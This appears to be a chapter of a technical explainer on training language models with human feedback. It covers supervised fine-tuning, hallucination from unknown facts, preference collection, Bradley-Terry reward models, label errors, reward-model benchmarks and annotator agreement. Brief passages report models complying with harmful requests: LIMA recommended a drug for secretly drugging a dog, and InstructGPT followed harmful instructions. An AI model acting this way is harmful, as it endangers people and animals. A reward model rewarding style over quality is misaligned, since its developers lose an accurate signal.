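A small set of demonstrations can leave gaps, and a few well-chosen additions can fill them. LIMA's original training set contained no conversations, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns when the researchers chatted with it. After they added 30 sample dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46. But 13 examples of refusing or partly refusing a request were not enough to make LIMA reliably safe. It responded safely to 6 of 10 malicious prompts, and when a user hinted at secretly drugging a neighbour's barking dog, it recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

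OpenAI found a similar gap. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it accepted the false premise because few of its training prompts contained false premises.

OpenAI also tested whether a much larger set of existing data could replace demonstrations. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections that recast older language-processing tasks as instructions. On customers' prompts, annotators rated both models slightly below the one trained on 13,000 demonstrations, probably because the collections didn't match what customers wanted. Classification and question answering, which are common in such collections because computers can mark them, made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%. The test favoured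 OpenAI's own data somewhat, since many of the judges had also written the demonstrations. Even so, it is good evidence that several thousand demonstrations of the tasks customers want can train a better model than a million examples of other tasks.

### Answers written by people or by models

A developer can also have another language model write the demonstrations, which is called distillation. This costs far less, but it is unclear whether human or machine-written demonstrations train a better model. Zhou and colleagues trained LIMA's base model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-written examples, and people usually preferred LIMA's answers. But LIMA's examples were also more carefully selected and more uniform in style, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote them.

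Machine-written answers can work very well for teaching reasoning. According to *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), relatively small models trained by distillation can reason better than ones trained with reinforcement learning. Training a model on its own answers may also keep it more accurate than training it on better-informed ones. In a 2024 study by Lin and colleagues, a model was less accurate after training on answers from a version that could look things up than after training on the plain model's answers. The looked-up text probably contained facts that the model being trained didn't know.

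### What demonstrations leave out

The SFT loss contains no information about which answers are bad. When training raises the probability of the demonstrated token, the other tokens become less likely by amounts that depend on how likely they were, not on how wrong they are. Suppose a prompt asks for the capital of Australia and the annotator wrote "Canberra". Training lowers the probability of "Sydney", which is wrong, and also of "The", which could have begun "The capital is Canberra". If the model had given these two tokens equal probability, training lowers them equally. Comparing a right answer with a wrong one supplies the missing information about which is bad.

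The quality of the model's answers also depends on how well annotators can write. In the earlier summarising experiments, the RLHF models usually beat the summaries written by Reddit posters, while the models trained to imitate those summaries did not, which suggests that this dependence matters. But the annotators' ability is not a strict limit. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow instructions in French, although its training data contained very little of either, probably because the base model already had these abilities. The annotators' ability matters most where the model could already write a better answer than they can, because SFT then trains it towards the worse one.

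The model also picks up the writers' habits. Zhou and colleagues often began their answers by acknowledging the question. When a parent asked LIMA how to help a clever six-year-old daughter make friends, it first said it was great that she was so smart. OpenAI's short demonstrations may also have led its SFT model to give short answers. In a test on toxic prompts, that model was the least toxic, but annotators liked its responses least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or garbled.

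Models pick up annotators' assumptions in the same way. If annotators answer tax questions as though everyone lived in the United States, a model can reduce its loss by answering the same way. There were about 40 annotators for 12,725 training items, an average of roughly 320 each, which is enough for one person's habits to have some influence.

### Teaching facts the model does not know

An annotator may correctly name the founder of a small museum when that name was not in the base model's training data. Fine-tuning on this answer reduces the loss by training the model to state something for which it has no basis. John Schulman, an InstructGPT researcher, and others suggested that such examples teach a model to fabricate, or "hallucinate", answers.

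Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this with Google's PaLM 2 and short factual questions. They collected 170 answers to each question from the model, using ten different sets of worked examples, and classed the fact as unknown if none of the answers was right. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

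The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When the researchers stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, it had learned few of them and they did almost no harm. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known facts learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown facts learned ÷ all examples)

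If half the facts in the training set are unknown to the model, learning all of those unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4 percentage points. With such a set, measured accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. Training only on unknown facts lowered accuracy far more. On questions the base model had answered reliably, accuracy fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

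Removing the unknown facts prevented most of the decline. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers for those facts with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. It therefore got 22% of all questions wrong instead of 57%, but it also got only 36% right instead of 43%. The model made fewer errors partly by declining questions it could have answered correctly.

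The experiment also counts against the strongest form of the LIMA hypothesis, that SFT teaches only format. If that were true, the choice of facts should not have mattered, but training on facts the model got right only some of the time gave better results than training on facts it always got right (43.6% against 40.5%).

Gekhman and colleagues used one model and very short answers. Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found the same effect in three more models, from the Qwen and Llama families. They trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts and tested the models on other facts they had known beforehand. These are the results for the smallest model:

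| Training | New facts learned | Other known facts still correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 95% | 78% |
| SFT on known facts only | None included | 96% |
| SFT on the attention layers only | 1% | 93% |
| SFT with self-distillation | Within 1.5 points of ordinary SFT | 91% |

Attention layers are the parts of a model that carry information between tokens. Changing only these taught the model the question format but almost none of the new facts. In self-distillation, the researchers briefly trained the model on known facts, froze a copy, and added a second term to the loss for later training:

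total loss = SFT loss + λ × divergence from the frozen copy's predictions

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The model could then learn new facts, but was penalized for changing its other predictions.

The effect was weaker on more realistic data. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, its accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below where it started. With self-distillation, accuracy ended 3.1 points above the start, and a language model judge rated the model's responses slightly higher.

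Kaplan and colleagues' results also count against Schulman's explanation for this kind of error. They taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had city-like names, such as "Bergadena", and others had random codes. Both kinds were equally unknown to the model, so if it were learning a general habit of guessing, both should have done similar harm. With a million new facts, the city-like names reduced accuracy on real places by 39 points and the codes by no more than 4. With 10,000 facts, the damage rose steadily from 2.1 to 10.3 points as the model's representations of the invented names became more similar to those of real cities. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that similar facts interfere with one another. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the model's answer for Milan towards Greece, in proportion to how similarly it represents the two names.

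However, forgetting where Milan is differs from inventing the founder of a museum the model doesn't know, and Schulman's explanation may still hold for the second. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a 2024 study in which fine-tuned models responded to unfamiliar questions the way the unfamiliar examples in their training data did. The "I don't know" result fits this too. An annotator who demonstrates facts the model lacks may therefore cause it both to lose knowledge and to develop a habit of guessing, and fixing one of these problems won't necessarily fix the other.

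These findings make it harder to decide when to stop training. OpenAI trained for 16 epochs because people liked the results, but in Kaplan's experiments the model learned the format within one or two epochs and then began to lose facts. The right number of epochs depends on the data and the size of each training step, but a developer who trains for longer to get more pleasing responses may make the model less accurate.

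### Compared with reinforcement learning

Several recent papers claim that reinforcement learning (RL), which trains on answers the model wrote itself, generalises better than SFT and causes less forgetting.

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares the two methods on an arithmetic card game and on navigation through street images. After training, the researchers changed the rules, such as the values of the face cards, or changed the appearance of the images. Models trained with RL performed well after both kinds of change, while models trained with SFT seemed to have memorised the original rules and performed poorly. But the RL models had first been trained with SFT, which they needed to produce answers in a stable format. The experiment therefore supports using RL after SFT rather than instead of it.

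Evidence on forgetting supports the same conclusion. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to answer science questions. The model learned the task faster with SFT, but SFT damaged more of the internal circuits behind its earlier abilities, and the model forgot more. The study tested only one small model on one kind of task, and it found only a correlation between circuit damage and forgetting.

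A common explanation, proposed by Shenfeld and colleagues in 2025, is that RL keeps the model closer to where it started. RL can only reinforce answers the model already produces occasionally, whereas a demonstration may contain text the model would almost never write. The circuit study found that distance from the starting model does not fully predict forgetting. Still, the explanation suggests improving SFT by training on text closer to the model's own. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) cites two studies in which this reduced forgetting. In one of them, a copy of the model sees the demonstration and guides the model as it writes its own answer.

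Other changes to the data also help. Ding and Wang (2025), in *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, generated general-purpose examples resembling the instructions a model had probably seen before and mixed them with the new specialist data. The model kept its general abilities and did better on the specialist task. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* reports that filtering the training examples can narrow the gap in generalisation between SFT and RL. Much of SFT's disadvantage therefore seems to come from the training text, which developers can change without switching to RL.

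RL can cause forgetting too. It left InstructGPT with lasting losses in reading comprehension and translation. The card-game and navigation experiments rewarded models for outcomes that a program could check, whereas the reward in RLHF comes from a model of people's preferences. Any advantage RLHF has over supervised fine-tuning therefore also depends on how well that model has captured those preferences.

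## Collecting rankings and training a reward model

Comparing answers is easier for annotators than writing demonstrations. As with the simulated robot's backflip, people can often recognise a good answer that they could not produce. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives this as one of the main reasons comparisons work so well.

However, judging isn't always easy. An annotator may have to run two programs to find out which one has a bug, or look up a drug to find out which of two confident answers gives the wrong dose. Comparisons save the most effort when annotators can tell which response is better just by reading both.

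A comparison also shows only which response is better, not whether either is good enough to give a user. Lambert points out that the preferred response may be wrong, as long as it is less wrong than the other. A model can still learn from such a pair.

### Pairs, rankings and scores

An annotator can compare two responses at a time or rank several at once. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses yield 6 and nine yield 36. The annotator reads each response only once, so ranking takes less reading per comparison, but the comparisons aren't independent. If she misreads one good response of nine and puts it last, all eight comparisons that involve it may be wrong. A ranking also can't record a circular preference, in which she likes A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A.

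An annotator can instead give each response its own score, say from 1 to 5. Scores show how good a response is by itself, but five levels are coarse. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, measured the differences that scores miss, using a dataset they built for the chip company Nvidia. Annotators first scored two responses and then compared them, with three to five people judging most pairs. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Converting scores into comparisons also gave disappointing reward models in the researchers' early experiments.

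Developers also have to decide whether to allow ties and whether to record how strongly an annotator prefers a response. Three projects chose differently:

| Project | Responses shown | Ties | Strength of preference | What training used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 4 to 9 | Encouraged | Not part of the ranking | Order only, without the ties |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | 2 | Not possible | 8-point scale | Direction only |
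| HelpSteer2-Preference | 2 | Not possible | Slightly better, better or much better | Direction and strength |

OpenAI lost some information by dropping the ties, since a tie suggests that two responses should have similar rewards. Wang and colleagues left out the tie option to make annotators look harder for small differences, but many pairs were still nearly tied. Annotators disagreed enough that the average judgement rounded to zero for 22% of pairs, which the researchers removed from the training set. A developer who collects only one forced choice per pair cannot identify these near-ties.

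When annotators must choose between similar responses, their choices may also reflect habits unrelated to quality. In Nvidia's data, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, and most of this gap came from slight preferences. Wang and colleagues consider it possible that annotators favour whatever they read last, but also that stronger models wrote more of the second responses.

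### Where the responses come from

The reward model will later score the policy's responses, so annotators should ideally compare responses similar to those. Models differ in their phrasing and typical mistakes. Lambert therefore advises collecting comparisons on responses from the current family of models, and he cites research that found this particularly important for RLHF. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons used responses from SFT models, and some used responses from models already trained with RLHF.

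This makes timing difficult. In Lambert's example, a small contract with a vendor costs about $500,000 and brings weekly batches of comparisons over six weeks. The developer can expect to throw away more of the early batches, while it and the vendor are still settling the instructions. If the developer replaces its model halfway through, the comparisons already collected describe a model it no longer uses. Some developers alternate between collection and training for this reason. Meta collected its data for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

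The responses also need to differ enough in quality for annotators to tell them apart. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and that the quality of a model's responses to a prompt follows a bell curve. They calculate that, for one combination of annotator skill and spread in quality, annotators would get 67.5% of comparisons right. Doubling either the skill or the spread would raise this to 77.8%.

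These figures come from a formula, not from observing people, but they suggest that a developer can improve its labels by sampling more varied responses as well as by hiring better annotators. The responses should not vary too much, though, because if one always wins, the comparisons don't measure how much better it is. Responses can also vary widely in quality while sharing the same cultural assumptions.

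### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

Suppose a user asks for a cruel joke about a colleague. Because OpenAI put helpfulness first in InstructGPT's training labels, annotators would probably have ranked a response with the joke above a refusal, and the reward model would probably have learned to give compliant responses high scores.

Ouyang and colleagues report that the finished models in most cases follow instructions even if that could cause harm, and describe this as perhaps the models' greatest limitation. When prompted to be as biased as possible, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. The researchers did not train a second model on rankings with the opposite priority, so their instructions to annotators are a likely but unproven cause of this compliance.

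OpenAI made this choice because a model trained to refuse harmful requests may start to refuse innocent ones, and because a crime novelist needs different limits from a children's tutor. But OpenAI reversed the priority for its final evaluation, so annotators judged InstructGPT by a standard its reward model had not learned.

Anthropic collected judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness in separate tasks. Annotators therefore did not have to weigh one against the other, but Anthropic then had to balance the two sets of comparisons. Nvidia avoided the conflict by leaving unsafe prompts out of its dataset.

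### The Bradley-Terry model

To turn comparisons into rewards, most developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It also works for ranking sports teams from the results of their matches:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards that the reward model gives to responses A and B. If they are 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the probability that an annotator prefers A is 0.73. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95.

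As in SFT, the loss is a negative logarithm, this time of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice:

loss = −log P(the annotator's choice)

If the annotator chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If she chooses B, which had a probability of 0.27, the loss is 1.31. Training moves the two rewards apart in the first case and towards each other in the second. The strength of this adjustment equals the probability of the response she rejected, which is 0.27 if she chooses A and 0.73 if she chooses B. The unexpected choice therefore affects the reward model almost three times as much as the expected one. This is useful if the annotator noticed something the reward model had missed, but harmful if she clicked the wrong button.

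The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so rewards of 11.2 and 10.2 give the same probability and loss as 1.2 and 0.2. Because annotators compare responses to the same prompt, training also doesn't determine how the rewards for one prompt compare with those for another. A reward of 2 for a poem and 1 for a recipe doesn't mean that the poem is better. The rewards from one of Nvidia's models ranged from −33.5 to 2.65 on a set of test responses. Before using its reward model in reinforcement learning, OpenAI shifted all the rewards by a constant so that annotators' demonstrations had an average reward of zero.

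The formula fits people's choices only under certain assumptions, which Sun and colleagues spell out. Each response must have one true value. Each annotator must perceive that value with some personal error and pick the response that seems better to her. The difference between her errors on the two responses must follow the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve. Under these assumptions, two annotators who disagree about a political joke are judging the same quantity and at least one has misjudged it, so the formula can't account for people who want different things.

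The model can't represent circular preferences either, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If A's reward is 1 higher than B's, and B's is 1 higher than C's, then A's is 2 higher than C's, so the model predicts that 88% of annotators will prefer A to C, whatever they actually choose.

Reward models also have far less data per item than sports leagues do. The public ranking site Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from different models, had about 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of more than 26,000 for each. In training data for a reward model, a response typically appears in only one or a few comparisons. These are too few to estimate its reward, so the reward model calculates the reward from the response's text, using what it has learned from other responses. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, this method recovers the true rewards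 up to a constant. The proof relies on assumptions that have to be checked separately.

### InstructGPT's reward model

OpenAI trained its reward model on rankings for 33,207 prompts, 26,584 from customers and 6,623 from annotators. Each prompt had four to nine responses, giving roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million comparisons before excluding ties. The researchers started from a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters and replaced its last layer, which produces probabilities for the next token, with one that produces a single number.

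At first they shuffled all the comparisons together, and the model overfitted within a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight comparisons, so the model was training on the same text up to eight times. The researchers solved this by keeping all comparisons from one prompt in the same batch, the group of examples that a model processes before each adjustment, and averaging their losses:

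loss for a prompt = −(1 ÷ number of comparisons) × sum of log P(the annotator's choice)

A prompt with 36 comparisons then counts no more than a prompt with 6. The method also takes less computation, because the model processes each of the nine responses once instead of once for every comparison. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. The researchers still stopped after one epoch, because the model quickly overfitted if they trained it longer.

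OpenAI used this one reward model to train policies of every size, up to 175 billion parameters. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could reach a lower loss on held-out comparisons, but its training was less stable and reinforcement learning with it would have required much more compute. In early experiments, the smaller reward model led to equally good policies.

### A test on unfamiliar annotators

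A reward model might learn the tastes of the people who ranked the responses. To check, Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the rankings from four groups and tested them on the fifth, leaving out a different group each time. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of choices by the group left out and 72.4% of choices by the groups they had trained on.

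The loss of 2.8 percentage points is small, though larger than the margins of error (0.9 and 0.4 points), so most of what the reward models had learned applied to other members of the same team. However, every group had passed the same screening test and followed the same instructions, so the result is not evidence about customers or about people in countries where OpenAI hired nobody. An average over about eight people also doesn't show whether the model predicts one person's choices badly.

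Both figures fall between the 50% that guessing would give and a limit set by disagreement among the annotators, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. If they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the others, a perfect model of the team's preferences would predict about 73% of individual choices. If every pair were equally contentious, it would predict about 84%. InstructGPT's reward model was therefore either close to the limit or some way below it, depending on how the disagreements were distributed.

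### Random errors and errors that lean one way

Some wrong labels are slips. Suppose 90% of people truly prefer response A to response B, but annotators accidentally record the opposite of their preference a fifth of the time. The share of labels that favour A is then

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these labels will put the rewards too close together. The true difference is log(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20, but the fitted difference is log(0.74 ÷ 0.26), or 1.05. Even if everyone truly preferred A, A would get only 80% of the labels, so the fitted difference cannot exceed 1.39.

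The reward model still ranks A above B, and it will order every pair correctly as long as annotators make mistakes at random and less than half the time. The right order is enough for choosing the best of several responses. In RLHF, the size of the difference in reward also matters, because developers weigh the reward against a penalty for moving the policy away from its starting model. If random errors halve the differences and the penalty stays the same, the policy changes less than it should.

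More data can make up for random errors. If a fifth of the labels are reversed at random, a developer needs roughly 2.8 times as many labels to detect a slight preference with the same confidence.

Errors that lean one way are worse than random ones. Suppose 60% of annotators would, on reflection, prefer the shorter of two responses, but they choose the longer one a fifth of the time, while those who prefer the longer one never slip. Only 48% of labels will favour the shorter response, and the reward model will put the two in the wrong order. If both groups slipped a fifth of the time, 56% of labels would favour the shorter response and the order would be right. When the errors lean one way, a larger dataset only makes the wrong result more certain. The reward model can also learn to score longer responses higher, including ones nobody compared, whereas random errors contain no pattern to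 learn. OpenAI's "smart copiers" probably resulted from errors that leaned one way.

Some of the errors in large public collections of comparisons seem to be systematic. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained reward models for the company Skywork AI on such collections, with many labels supplied by language models. Adding 12 million unchecked comparisons did not improve their starting model, but adding checked ones did. The model improved further when they took comparisons that people or language models had judged to be the wrong way round, reversed them, and returned them to the training data. If the errors had been purely random, the 12 million extra comparisons should have helped at least a little. However, those comparisons may also have been repetitive, so this evidence is only suggestive.

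Liu and colleagues also tested how people should check labels. Their starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks. The average rose to 71.4 when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, to 72.1 when they also had notes on what a good response would need, and to 74.2 when they followed a detailed procedure, with a search engine for facts and another model to run code. The researchers used a different set of comparisons for each method, and these sets gave results up to 0.6 points apart before checking. The 0.4-point gain could therefore be chance, but the 3.2-point gain is too large for that. Annotators' tools and time probably affect the reward model, at least for questions with checkable answers.

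### Predicting scores instead of choices

A developer that has scores can train a reward model to predict them directly, which statisticians call regression. The loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − annotators' score)²

If annotators rate a response 3 for helpfulness and the model predicts 2.2, the loss is 0.64. Unlike Bradley-Terry rewards, these predictions have the same meaning as the annotators' ratings. On Nvidia's scale from 0 to 4, a 4 means perfectly helpful whatever the prompt, so a developer can use the model to score demonstrations and discard those below 3.

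For years nobody could say which approach produced better reward models, because each needs different data. Wang and colleagues (ICLR 2025) compared them using both kinds of label for the same responses, with 6,766 pairs for training. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the reward model gives the better response a higher reward, averaged over four categories of prompt.

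They also tried two ways of using the strength of preference, m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". One subtracts m from the difference in rewards before calculating the loss, so that training pushes the rewards further apart when the preference is stronger. The other multiplies the loss by m, which has the same effect as repeating the comparison m times in the data. If the preferred response has a reward of 1.2, the other has 0.2 and the label is "much better", subtracting gives a loss of 2.13 and multiplying gives 0.94.

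| Reward model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, direction only | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, strength subtracted | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry, loss multiplied by strength | 92.7 |
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Regression first, then Bradley-Terry with multiplied loss | 93.7 |

The best Bradley-Terry model and the regression model score too closely to tell which is better. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters little as long as the loss uses everything annotators recorded. Combining the two worked slightly better than either alone, probably because scores and comparisons contain partly different information. Extrapolating the change between the two training steps then brought the score to 94.1.

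Annotators had also explained their choices in writing, but a model trained to write such an explanation before naming the better response scored only 88.1. These results all come from one dataset and one base model, and the differences are small enough that another dataset could change the order.

### How reward models are tested

By 2025, many reward models scored above 90 on RewardBench. To check whether differences in these scores still reflected differences in quality, Liu and colleagues tested 31 leading open models on RewardBench and several newer benchmarks. Models that improved from about 80 to above 90 on RewardBench did not reliably improve on the others. Five well-known models scored between 93 and 95 on RewardBench but predicted people's choices in another benchmark, PPE Preference, only 62% to 64% of the time. Part of this gap reflects disagreement among people, which makes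 a perfect score on PPE Preference impossible. But the high RewardBench scores still overstate how well these models predict what an ordinary user will prefer.

Some of RewardBench's labels also come from GPT-4. Wang and colleagues compared their best model with an earlier one from Skywork on the benchmark's difficult chat prompts. The two scored within 2.2 points where people had chosen the better response, but the Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had chosen it. The Skywork model's training data included comparisons judged by GPT-4, so part of its lead probably came from learning to match GPT-4's choices.

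Newer benchmarks can detect systematic errors. RM-Bench varies the style of the better and worse responses separately from their content. An updated version of the same Skywork model chose correctly 88.9% of the time when style favoured the better response, but only 42.1% of the time when style favoured the worse one, which is worse than chance. Yet it scored 94.3 on RewardBench. An 8-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained on their checked comparisons scored 97.0% and 86.5% in the same two conditions. They used the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, so that loss does not by itself make a reward model favour style. Better data is the most likely reason for the improvement, although the two models also had different base models.

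Other tests have the reward model pick the best of several responses, which is harder than choosing between two. If its errors were independent, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would rank the best response above three others 73% of the time. These tests also better reflect how developers use reward models, because a single bad response with a high reward can skew training.

None of these tests measures whether the reward model produces a better policy, which is what developers ultimately want. In *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course, Lambert calls accuracy on benchmarks like RewardBench "a proxy for a proxy". Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which RewardBench scores were only weakly linked to later results, such as the quality of a trained policy, and higher scores sometimes went with worse results.

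A reward model's benchmark score is only loosely linked to the quality of the policy trained with it, partly because the training algorithm also matters. Wang and colleagues used their best reward model to train the same starting model with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and REINFORCE. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests on which GPT-4-Turbo judges the responses, the starting model scored 55.7. PPO raised this to 58.6 and REINFORCE to 85.0. REINFORCE also produced longer responses, which judges often favour, but it kept a clear lead on another benchmark that corrects for length (57.6 against 43.8). Both policies were trained with the same reward model, so nobody could have predicted from its benchmark score which would be better. To find that out, a developer has to train the policies and have people compare their responses, which is much slower and more expensive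 than running the reward model on a benchmark.

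## Measuring how often annotators disagree, and why

Disagreement among annotators limits how well any reward model can predict their choices. Developers measure it by having two or more people judge the same responses. The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two annotators give the same judgement.

An agreement rate means little without knowing how often people would agree by guessing. Two people who choose between two responses by tossing coins agree half the time. If they label passages as safe or unsafe, and each marks a random 90% as safe, they agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa, the most common measure of chance-corrected agreement, allows for this:

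kappa = (agreement rate − agreement by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. InstructGPT's annotators agreed about 73% of the time. For a balanced choice between two responses, that gives a kappa of (0.73 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.46. In the example with safe and unsafe passages, 82% agreement gives a kappa of 0.

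When annotators give scores, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 5. Krippendorff's alpha has the same scale as kappa but works with any number of annotators, even if some skipped items.

### What a 73% agreement rate can hide

Depending on how the disagreements are distributed, a 73% agreement rate limits a reward model's accuracy on individual choices to somewhere between 73% and 84%. The upper figure applies if, on every pair of responses, each annotator independently picks the majority's favourite with the same probability, p. Two annotators agree if both pick it or if neither does, so

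p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73

which makes p about 0.84. The lower figure applies if annotators are unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the other 54%.

Results from OpenAI's summarising project suggest which of these is closer to the truth. Stiennon and colleagues had some comparisons labelled by both a researcher and several annotators. A single annotator agreed with the researcher 72% of the time, and the majority of three annotators did so 77% of the time. Taking the majority should raise the figure to about 78% if every pair had the same p, and should not raise it at all if annotators were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Most pairs of summaries therefore probably had a favourite, assuming that the researchers shared the annotators' preferences. The calculation can't show whether the people who chose the other summary made a mistake or simply liked it better.

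### Published agreement rates

How often annotators agree depends heavily on which responses they compare, so the same people can look reliable on one test and unreliable on another. When Stiennon and colleagues judged summaries themselves, they agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest comparisons, between a model's summary and a person's, and about 65% of the time on the hardest, between two summaries from the same RLHF model.

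Their agreement rose to about 95% in cases they had discussed with one another. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) cautions about this figure. Discussion can reveal a detail that somebody missed, but people may also give way to a more senior or more persistent colleague.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues found about 63% agreement between their researchers and their crowdworkers, and called it poor. They had chosen workers mainly for the quality of their writing and had not removed those who often disagreed with the researchers. The loose instructions probably caused some of the disagreement. Mistakes probably caused some too, since workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The figure doesn't measure how often the workers agreed with one another.

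Ziegler and colleagues reported that researchers and annotators agreed only 38% of the time when choosing the best of four summaries of Reddit posts. Guessing would have produced 25% agreement.

More recent projects vary just as much. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which proposes training separate models for helpfulness and harmlessness, reports 61.65% agreement among crowdworkers who gave one overall preference. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 computer science students relabel 720 of Anthropic's pairs. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowdworkers rated 900 responses. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated kappas for two public datasets, MultiPref and Nvidia's HelpSteer2.

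| Data | Whose judgements | Agreement rate | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Annotators who produced the training data | 72.6% | About 0.45 |
| InstructGPT | Second group, hired to check the results | 77.3% | About 0.55 |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Researchers | 73% | About 0.46 |
| Summaries (Stiennon and colleagues) | Annotators | 72% | About 0.44 |
| Anthropic's 2022 assistant | Researchers and crowdworkers | 63% | About 0.26 |
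| Summaries, best of four (Ziegler and colleagues) | Researchers and annotators | 38% | About 0.17 |
| *Safe RLHF*, one overall question | Crowdworkers | 61.65% | About 0.23 |
| Anthropic's pairs, relabelled (Dsouza and Kovatchev) | Students, with a "no preference" option | 59% | 0.40 (weighted) |
| MultiPref | Crowdworkers | Not reported | 0.268 (weighted) |
| HelpSteer2 | Crowdworkers | Not reported | 0.389 (weighted) |
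| *HumanAgencyBench* | One crowdworker and the average of the others | Not reported | 0.320 (alpha) |

The values marked "about" are calculated from the agreement rates, assuming that guessing would pick each response equally often. The others come from the sources, which use different scales and weights, so small differences in this column mean little. The *HumanAgencyBench* figure is also worse than it looks, because an average contains less random error than a single judgement and so should be easier to agree with.

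A kappa between 0.2 and 0.5 means that one annotator's choice is weak evidence of what another would choose. Good annotators can also produce values this low, because developers often ask them to compare responses from one model or from similar models, and many of these are nearly equally good.

### What annotators disagree about

Zhang and colleagues' study (first circulated in 2024, published at ICML in 2025) is the most detailed attempt to explain these disagreements. It analyzes two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref contains about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four of 189 crowdworkers. HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 pairs, and three to five of roughly 1,000 workers in the United States scored both responses in each pair. The original release of HelpSteer2 left out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers obtained the full set of individual labels.

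A pair of responses counted as having diverging preferences if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless every annotator either called it a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverged in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

These shares are less striking than they seem, because a single dissenter can be enough for a pair to count as a disagreement. If four annotators each pick the majority's favourite 84% of the time, at least one of them will dissent on about half of all pairs, even if every dissent is a mistake. The two datasets also used different numbers of annotators and different scales. Pairs where some annotators strongly preferred one response and others strongly preferred the other are better evidence of real division. They made up 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

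To find the causes, Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause | What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | How much detail to include | 38% | 44% |
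| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified task | Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Errors | Invented facts or broken text | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Which piece of creative writing is better | 14% | 22% |
| Refusal against refusal | How to refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether a response is acceptable | 16% | 0% |
| Complexity | How much the user already knows | 10% | 10% |
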